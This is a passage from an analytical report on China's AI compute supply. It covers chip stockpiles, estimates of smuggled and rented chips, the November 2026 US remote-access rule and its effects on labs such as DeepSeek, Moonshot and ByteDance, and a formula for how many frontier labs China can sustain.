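| If a lab needs as much compute as | T in H100e | Labs at f = 30% | Labs at f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
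| SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 | 615,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2024 | 386,000 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI at the end of 2023 | 103,000 | 8.2 | 13.6 |

The number of labs China can support ranges from about one to more than a dozen, and most of that range comes from T. The values of T in the table differ by a factor of 17, while ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for C changes the result by a factor of 2.7. Better counts of smuggled chips therefore wouldn't settle the number of labs.

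The compute a lab needs to count as frontier, T, depends on how far behind the leader it is allowed to be. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the past two years, so each year of permitted lag cuts T to about a quarter. A lab allowed to trail by twelve months needs roughly the compute OpenAI had a year earlier, and by that standard China could support two to four labs at the end of 2025. But probably nine or more Chinese labs are within twelve months of the frontier.

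If nine frontier labs in China share 30 to 50 per cent of 2.8 million H100e, they have on average no more than 93,000 to 156,000 each, or 5 to 9 per cent of what OpenAI had. They can manage with less partly because OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion users, and a lab with fewer users can do without most of that. The rest of the difference must come from methods of building models that use less compute.

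An estimate from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, implies a similar T. In leaked records of a mid-2026 meeting with investors, he said that training a model as large as today's largest would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. If a GB300 is equivalent to a B200, that is about 115,000 H100e, and China's supply would be enough for seven to twelve labs with that amount each. However, his estimate covers only the training of one model, and a lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers.

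### What 2026 added

China's stock of AI chips grew in 2026, though probably much more slowly than OpenAI's. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 chips. If most were H200s, that is nearly twice as much compute as China had ever bought legally, but few arrived. Nvidia had only one substantial quarter of licensed Hopper sales, worth $2.4 billion. Even at about $12,000 each, the price of the much weaker H20, that would have bought fewer than 200,000 chips.

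Chinese chipmakers probably added more. Chan (2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a US House committee that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, planned 500,000 accelerators. At Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one GB300, Huawei's chips would equal about 430,000 H100e. Cambricon's would equal about 130,000 if they are no better than its earlier ones.

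These sources add at most about 760,000 H100e, which is about 40 per cent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. Smaller chipmakers, smugglers and new data centres abroad would add more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If T triples while C grows by 40 per cent, the limit on the number of labs falls by about half in a year.

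China's own demand is also growing fast. ChinaTalk calculates that the country will need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its inference work doubles that year, and about 11 million if that work grows fivefold, as the world's has recently. These totals depend on the doubtful last step of the estimate for early 2026, but the ratios don't. C is growing by perhaps half, so f has to fall unless companies turn customers away.

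### The first stockpiles

DeepSeek's first chips came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the fund and later founded DeepSeek, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project, according to Fortune (2025). One of his business partners recalled him talking about building a cluster of 10,000 chips. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said, because only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba seemed able to build one.

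By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many A100s, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The stockpile was small, equivalent to about 3,200 H100s and only 5 per cent of the roughly 198,000 A100s that ChinaTalk thinks China bought before the controls. But it gave DeepSeek, which Liang founded in 2023, a reserve that other start-ups founded that spring lacked. He didn't have to ask a cloud company for chips or an investor for the money to rent them.

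DeepSeek owed its success only partly to chips it had bought before the controls. Those chips gave it early experience, but it says it trained V3 on H800s, which came later. Its best-known models depended mainly on the year in which China could still buy nearly unrestricted hardware.

CSIS reports that American officials expected Nvidia to need several years to design a chip for the Chinese market. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses that it can blow to switch off faulty parts, and it could turn an A100 into an A800 by blowing certain ones. Former officials told CSIS that the government clearly understood the problem by December 2022, ten months before it closed the loophole.

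In the meantime, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, according to ChinaTalk. That is roughly 155,000 H100 equivalents, or two and a half times what they had bought in A100s during the two years before the controls. They were buying during a boom, so they might have bought even more without the rule.

Nobody has published a full list of China's AI chip buyers. In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H800s, which would be about 9 per cent of all H800s sold in China. With that many, DeepSeek could have completed V3's final training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in under twelve days.

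After October 2023, the H20 was the main chip China bought legally. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100s by peak speed. By then, the orders were so large that the platform companies dominated them.

### What the platform companies own

The platform companies don't publish how many chips they have, so their capital spending is the best available guide, though it also covers buildings, ordinary servers and power equipment.

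ByteDance's capital expenditure in 2024 was an estimated 80 billion yuan ($11 billion), nearly as much as that of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. In May 2026 it raised its plan for the year by at least 25 per cent and gave Chinese chips a larger share, according to Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. The new plan came to more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion. Later that month, GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) described reports that the company was considering as much as $70 billion. Because the two figures are so far apart, the safest estimate is at least $30 billion.

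The others have been catching up. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. In the three months to June, Alibaba spent 67.7 billion, Tencent 52.8 billion and Baidu 11.4 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

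Start-ups have far less money than large companies such as Tencent. In mid-2026, DeepSeek raised a record sum of just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, including 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter was about the same as the entire round.

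The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). ByteDance isn't listed, so its spending probably comes on top of that. Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

The platform companies can't devote all these chips to frontier models. Of the 237,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are used for running models, about 30,000 go to recommendation systems for short videos and online shops, and about 50,000 go to business customers. ByteDance could therefore easily have ten times DeepSeek's hardware but less than ten times as much for its next large model.

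Each of the three largest platform companies also has an in-house or affiliated chip supplier. Alibaba owns T-Head, which has sold an estimated 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e). Tencent has a stake in the chipmaker Enflame, and ByteDance is developing its own chips. These ties became more valuable in November 2026, when Washington restricted the use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

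Chinese factories can't meet existing demand for chips, according to the same article. If three of the country's largest buyers now order more, smaller customers will probably wait longer. Supply is concentrated among large buyers in the market for Chinese chips, as it is in the market for Nvidia's.

### Renting from a competitor

A start-up can train a model on chips rented from a cloud company, which buys and connects the hardware and supplies the power. Renting saves the start-up from paying for a data centre in advance, and it lets a lab with two hundred employees use a cluster that it could not build itself.

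China's large cloud companies also develop AI models. A company with a thousand spare chips can give them to its own researchers, use them to run its apps, or rent them to a start-up whose models compete with its own models and apps. This choice hardly matters when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage it determines how fast the start-up can work.

Cloud companies still have good reason to rent chips to competitors, because they earn income from it and some own shares in their customers. Stan notes that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent back several of China's top labs, and Tencent put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek's funding round. A start-up may return part of such an investment to the investor by renting its compute. This arrangement probably keeps some labs operating that would otherwise run out of chips or money, but it also makes them less independent than they appear in a count of labs.

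American labs also rely on other companies' hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, and Anthropic rents from Google, a direct competitor. So the export controls didn't create this dependence, but they may have made it riskier for Chinese labs. An American lab that falls out with one cloud company can turn to several others with large stocks of the latest chips. A Chinese lab has fewer alternatives, and foreign cloud companies have been harder for it to use since November 2026.

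Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Chinese cloud companies have favoured their own models, because the contracts are private. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments during the 2026 Spring Festival to free up chips for its models, and several clouds limited customers' usage in the same season. But most of those limits applied to using models to answer requests, so they provide little evidence about long leases for training.

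### Which labs are rich in compute?

Commentators often describe DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as the few Chinese labs with plenty of compute. Of the three, only Alibaba clearly fits.

In 2022, DeepSeek's parent company was one of five Chinese firms with 10,000 A100s. By mid-2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, much of it added in the previous two months, according to leaked remarks to investors by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reported by Digital Citizen. That is about 1 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Liang also told the investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the bigger internet companies got, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He estimated that a model on the scale of the largest ones would take more than twelve times that many. He reportedly added that the bigger companies needed Huawei's chips more than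 DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

These numbers may be unreliable. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), said it hadn't verified the transcript. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, did see minutes of the meeting, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes Liang from them as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." Liang also had a reason to stress how few chips he has, because he was asking for money to buy them.

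SemiAnalysis's inventory from early 2025 lists at least 10,000 each of the H100, H800 and A100 for DeepSeek, plus 30,000 H20s, or about 28,000 H100e in total. Liang's figure for a year and a half later is only 20,000, most of them new. The two figures conflict unless Liang left out older chips, and one of them is probably wrong. Under either figure, DeepSeek had less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

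Moonshot belongs on the list even less, at least as an owner of chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information, according to which Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. AsiaOne adds that Moonshot warned it might need more than a year between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost access to foreign data centres. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters shows that Moonshot could use a great many chips for a while, but not that it can keep access to them.

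ByteDance belongs on the list more than any other company. It has been spending heavily for longer than its competitors, and the cluster it rents from the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of compute abroad. Foreign analysts may overlook ByteDance because it doesn't release the weights of its best models. Tencent also belongs on the list, although its models have a weaker reputation than its budget would suggest.

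ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have the most compute among Chinese labs, but ranking the labs by model quality gives a different order. Moonshot had the smallest measured lag of any Chinese lab in 2026, and DeepSeek was close behind Alibaba. The concentration hypothesis is right that chips gather in a few large companies, but its further claim that good models do too has mostly been wrong so far.

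### Signs of shortage in 2026

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that American compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while "just fulfilling delivery requirements" took most of Alibaba's. In terms of the formula, he was complaining about both f and C. Business Today's *'Stretched thin'* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years at less than 20 per cent.

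Lin's range is about right. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five largest American cloud and internet companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, at least thirteen times as much as all Chinese companies combined. OpenAI has closer to 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said that the gap between Chinese and American labs might still be growing. He argued that Chinese successes with open models hide this, because the best American models are mostly closed. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottlenecks were software and chip production, above all the lithography machines that print circuits. But he thought a bigger problem was that too few people in China take risks on unproven ideas.

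Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cited a sceptical analyst of Chinese technology, who suggested that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200. The timing fits, since Beijing was reportedly about to decide on those imports and the American rule allowing the sales took effect five days after the summit. Alibaba and Tencent were also obvious customers.

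The complaint may still be true despite the motive for making it. Zhipu had listed its shares that same week, so its founder had little to gain from telling the public that his industry might be falling further behind. Yao also emphasized risk-taking, which would have been an odd way to lobby for chips. Stronger evidence came three months later, when companies began turning away paying customers.

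In April 2026 a severe shortage of computing power led both start-ups and cloud companies to limit their services and raise prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). A machine-written digest that Caixin publishes with the article gives the details:

- Zhipu had cut sales of its coding subscription to 20 per cent of their earlier level in January. It raised prices in February and March, and on 13 April it gave some subscribers refunds.
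- Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi, and DeepSeek had an outage of nearly twelve hours in late March.
- ByteDance restricted access to Doubao and switched off one of its phone features over the Spring Festival.
- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and the premium one often sold out.
- Tencent's and Baidu's clouds set periodic quotas for heavy users.

The immediate cause was a jump in demand. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as a chatbot answering a simple question. The shortage also extended beyond China. TSMC couldn't make enough chips for the world's data centres, and in the same month Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent programs. The export controls made it harder for Chinese companies to buy more chips, but some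 rationing would probably have happened without the controls.

The shortage affected companies that own chips as well as those that rent them, which fits poorly with a simple version of the concentration hypothesis, in which scarcity mainly hurts small labs. If that were right, Alibaba and ByteDance should have been able to keep selling while Moonshot and Zhipu turned customers away, but the two larger companies had more customers to serve, so they ran short too. Large companies do have more choice about where to cut. Alibaba could stop other work to protect training, while a start-up that sells little besides access to its models loses revenue whenever it does the same.

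The rationing is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that four-fifths of China's chips were idle. Some chips may have been in the wrong place, or too slow or unreliable for the work. But companies don't usually refund customers while most of their hardware is idle, so the 2.8 million figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

Chan told Congress that compute constrains Chinese start-ups in particular because of export controls and a lack of capital. The lack of capital would remain even if the controls were lifted. OpenAI plans to spend almost seven times as much on compute in 2026 as DeepSeek raised in its record funding round, so DeepSeek couldn't afford to match it.

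Liang expects the number of Chinese labs to fall. In an unofficial transcript of the investor meeting, which Momentum Works published in its newsletter The Low Down, he says that China has "far too many" companies building foundation models, which spreads resources thin, and that three or four will remain in real competition. His reasoning is mainly about profit. He says that companies are building their own models because they think the margins are high, and that some may stop when they find out the margins aren't.

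## Smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the November 2026 rule

About half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate for early 2026 came from banned chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies legally rented in data centres abroad. Both channels softened the controls and may have kept labs going that would otherwise have run short of compute. In November 2026 Washington restricted the rentals and, to hinder smuggling, tightened controls on chip exports to five countries. It may therefore become clear over the next year which labs depended on these channels.

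### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about three times the combined peak speed of all the H20s that China bought legally. It is based on an estimate of chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and another of chips on sale inside China.

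The estimate of missing chips starts with known allegations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of that. US prosecutors say that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that was passing servers on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

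Courts have not yet ruled on many of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly say only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. Epoch AI therefore discounts both cases and allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

Epoch AI then adds an estimate of undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and reporters caught about a quarter of all diverted chips, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it treats anything from 10 to 80 per cent as plausible. The result depends heavily on this rate. If the known cases delivered 200,000 H100e, for example, a detection rate of 80 per cent implies a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent implies 2 million. The middle estimate by this method is 530,000 H100e.

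Epoch AI estimates the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and then adds some chips for buyers who arranged their own imports. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e.

Averaging the two estimates produces a narrower range than either has alone. That range may be too narrow, because both methods depend on what journalists found out, and five of the smaller cases appear on both lists.

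ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it assumes older chips. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and which Chinese companies could not legally import. The two estimates aren't independent, since both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using Epoch's figure would raise ChinaTalk's national total by only about 7 per cent.

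Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia is only one route into China, so the customs records are also consistent with a total of several hundred thousand.

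SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. If all the chips were B200s, the total would be nearer 1.6 million H100e. The higher figure doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's estimate, which stops at the end of 2025.

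Nanos and colleagues' most striking statistic, that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, is also their weakest evidence of smuggling. As they explain, China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. A legal server that travels through a third country would create the same mismatch.

The prices are more convincing, because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Licensed H200s could explain some of the 2026 trade, but Nvidia's licensed sales were far smaller than the $11 billion or more that Nanos and colleagues find suspicious. Large-scale smuggling clearly happened, though the quantity is uncertain by a factor of five.

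### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent a chip that it was not allowed to import, because the controls applied to shipping chips and a rented chip stayed in its data centre, for example in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that such rentals were legal even if the data centre was in the United States.

In *AI*, a commentary on Wall Street Journal reporting, Parekh (2026) argues that the US government had mostly chosen this arrangement, and for good reasons. One advantage is that a foreign operator keeps physical control of the chips and can cut off a tenant if US policy changes, which nobody can do with chips smuggled into China.

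Overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The share is 36 per cent by ChinaTalk's figures. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress projected that this rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. By the end of 2027 it could be about a third of China's AI compute, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (ABC News, 2026).

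These estimates are less consistent than they look. ChinaTalk had already counted about 1 million rented H100e at the beginning of 2026, a year before the institute's starting point. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, concludes that the true figure could be between 670,000 and 9 million, because cloud companies don't publish it.

The upper limit is the most computing power China could possibly use. The calculation starts with the H100e held by the main American cloud providers, about 16 million of the 20 million sold since 2022, and subtracts what American labs rent. China could use the remaining 9 million only if nearly every other customer left. The lower limit is much closer to the other estimates.

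The projected growth of 1.8 million H100e in 2027 would be more than twice what licensed imports and the two largest Chinese chip designers probably added in 2026. If the November rule holds, Chinese labs will lose that growth as well as many of the foreign chips they use now.

### Who used the smuggled and rented chips

Dealers in smuggled chips rarely name their customers, but many of the reported orders were small enough for a start-up. In press reports collected by Epoch AI, one dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) notes that several start-ups and dealers told reporters that banned chips were easy to get. One founder estimated in 2024 that more than 100,000 H100s were already in China.

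Some buyers had no connection to frontier models. An electrical appliance company placed one of the largest known single orders, 2,400 chips for $120 million. The small orders may not be typical, since most of the documented volume comes from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, whose final customers are largely unknown.

Smuggling may have helped smaller labs more than large platform companies. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, but a platform company with foreign customers and export licences to lose takes a bigger risk by buying them. The leaked remark by DeepSeek's founder about acquiring banned chips fits this, but it doesn't show how many DeepSeek has.

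Start-ups may find it harder than large companies to rent computing capacity, though renting should suit them even better because they don't have to build anything. Many customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and a start-up may not last three. Data-centre operators also have to borrow money to buy chips, and banks will be more willing to lend if the tenant is a large company such as ByteDance.

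Alibaba and ByteDance were moving model training to foreign data centres before the rule. TechSpot reported that a data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally.

A start-up could still get access to a sizeable cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 server racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million after its supplier found it a customer, the Chinese start-up INF Tech. The chips are equivalent to about 5,300 H100s, roughly a quarter of what DeepSeek reportedly had in mid-2026. INF Tech is not one of the fifteen organisations in the count of frontier developers, so access to chips evidently wasn't enough to make it one.

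ByteDance and Alibaba probably rented far more foreign compute than Moonshot, but Moonshot depended on it more and reportedly needed it for Kimi K3. Even with the rented chips, Moonshot nearly reached its server limit after the model's release and paused new subscriptions while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. ByteDance could lose ten times as many rented chips as Moonshot and still have enough in China to train a model, while Moonshot might not have enough left.

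### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

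The November 2026 rule stayed in force after 23 November.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provision. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The provision also covers companies based in Macau and in other countries under a US arms embargo, and foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. Compute is significant above 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. In H100s, the limit is

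12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or only about 330 B200s. INF Tech's Indonesian cluster would exceed it about seven times over. A cluster just under the limit would need about five months to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3. That might be tolerable for a model from 2024, but it is far too slow for one meant to compete in 2027. A lab could still use such a cluster for small experiments.

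The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If so, three labs renting 300 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit, and a small lab could lose access because of how many chips other Chinese customers rent.

Several data centres count as one if their operator has linked them to share work and data as a single system. Otherwise a company could rent a large cluster without a licence if it were spread across several buildings. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later made available to Chinese customers.

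AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of SemiAnalysis's research, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster describes it more narrowly, as BIS regulating what people do with chips already subject to its controls. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address remote access more directly.

This distinction could matter for chips that are already installed. An operator that was serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it may worry an operator with one Chinese tenant and no plans to expand less. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

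*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance can keep using chips in overseas data centres to choose videos for TikTok, and Alibaba can use them to recommend products. Both might move more of this work abroad to free chips at home for training. Moonshot has no large recommendation business, so the exemption gives companies like ByteDance and Alibaba an advantage over it.

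A separate provision requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the data centre will serve ByteDance above the limit.

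The provision on the five countries should make smuggling harder, but the rule as a whole makes it more attractive. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China in about three months. Labs that lose their foreign data centres now have a similar reason to look for chips on the black market, which could offset part of the loss.

### The first weeks

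By 5 December the rule was sixteen days old, and the deadline for existing rentals was more than two months away. The effects observed so far are on deliveries and money. It is too early to see any effect on the quality of Chinese models.

At least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to South-East Asia, according to a Maybank strategist quoted by Kok and colleagues. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. If that includes multi-year contracts, the annual loss is much smaller.

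According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported on 12 November that, before the rule came, a large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving foreign capacity and smaller labs were considering it. Reuters cited three unnamed people. A reservation probably won't help much, because the rule also covers existing rentals.

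The evidence for individual companies varies a good deal:

| Company | Reported effect | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Major releases could be more than a year apart instead of six months; Kimi K4 probably late | Company's warning and press report |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 probably late | Press report |
| Tencent | Next Hunyuan models could take longer to train | President's public statement |
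| Alibaba | May reduce its long-term target for data centres | Chief executive's public statement |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre | Press report of an event |

Every entry is a forecast except ByteDance's loan, which was still a proposal. Tencent and Alibaba made their forecasts in public, where investors can hold them to account, but a company that expects delays for other reasons may also blame them on the rule.

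Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company started renting abroad, according to ABC News. Alibaba was still assessing the consequences. It released a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, that same week, but this is little evidence of the rule's effects because Alibaba must have trained the model earlier.

Moonshot's warning could affect the count of frontier developers, which requires a new base model every year. If Kimi K4 takes longer than that and nothing else replaces K3, Moonshot will drop out of the count in July 2027, despite its small lag, though it could return a few months later with K4. A lab that releases a model every fourteen months is weaker than one that releases a model every six months, but it hasn't given up pre-training.

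The expected delay of GLM-5.5 is harder to attribute to Z.ai's loss of chips, because American companies have also been blocking distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a more capable model's answers.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If nine months is the total lag of the best Chinese labs, they would stay within the twelve-month limit but miss the six-month one. If it is added to their present lag, even Moonshot would miss both.

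### Will start-ups lose the most?

In an interview with Kok and colleagues, Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist, predicted fierce competition for the chips inside China. He considers Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba best placed because they invested early in data centres and hardware at home. He thinks Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from these competitors. Buying Chinese chips instead will be slow. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and customers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

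The start-ups may eventually be hurt too, although the platform companies rented more foreign chips and so have more to lose. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are already shifting their budgets towards Chinese chips, and a platform company that loses capacity in Malaysia can take back capacity that it rents out in China. This could leave a start-up short of capacity even if it never used a foreign data centre.

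Ho's argument is weaker on how much hardware a lab needs. Moonshot and DeepSeek have done well with little, and Baidu's place on his list shows that it has chips but doesn't establish that it has a frontier model. The platform companies may also prefer to keep supplying the start-ups they part-own. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Open weights would make that easier, because foreign companies can run a Chinese model on their own chips for their own customers.

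The formula for the number of labs gives a rough estimate of the effect. If China lost all its compute abroad, 30 per cent of its total, and nothing else changed, a supply sufficient for nine labs would be enough for about six. The actual loss should be smaller if BIS grants licences, and recommendation systems can stay abroad regardless. But the formula divides the loss evenly among labs, whereas Moonshot could lose most of its training capacity and Baidu hardly any.

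If the concentration hypothesis is right, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax should fall behind in 2027 while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent keep releasing models on schedule. The three start-ups last released new base models in June or July 2026, so they will begin to drop out of the count in summer 2027 unless they release others before then. A similar delay at all six companies would suggest a general shortage that does not favour the largest companies.

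Even if the predicted pattern appears, it could have causes other than the loss of remote access. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China two days before the rule took effect, and Z.ai faces blocks on distillation at the same time. Moonshot is probably the most informative case, because its dependence on foreign chips was documented before the rule and it has given a specific forecast of the delay.

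## How cheaper training, open weights and distillation kept more labs going

If nine Chinese labs are within a year of the frontier, each has on average 5 to 9 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They keep up with so little compute partly because they have lowered T, the compute a lab needs to stay competitive. They use training methods that need less compute, copy designs that other labs have already tested, and train on the answers of stronger models.

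The size of a pre-training run is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

A model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses to process a token. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. This took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that the training used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Newspapers often quoted that figure as the cost of the model, though DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and test runs.

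The table compares V3 with an American model and three later Chinese ones. The Chinese figures come from the labs' own reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
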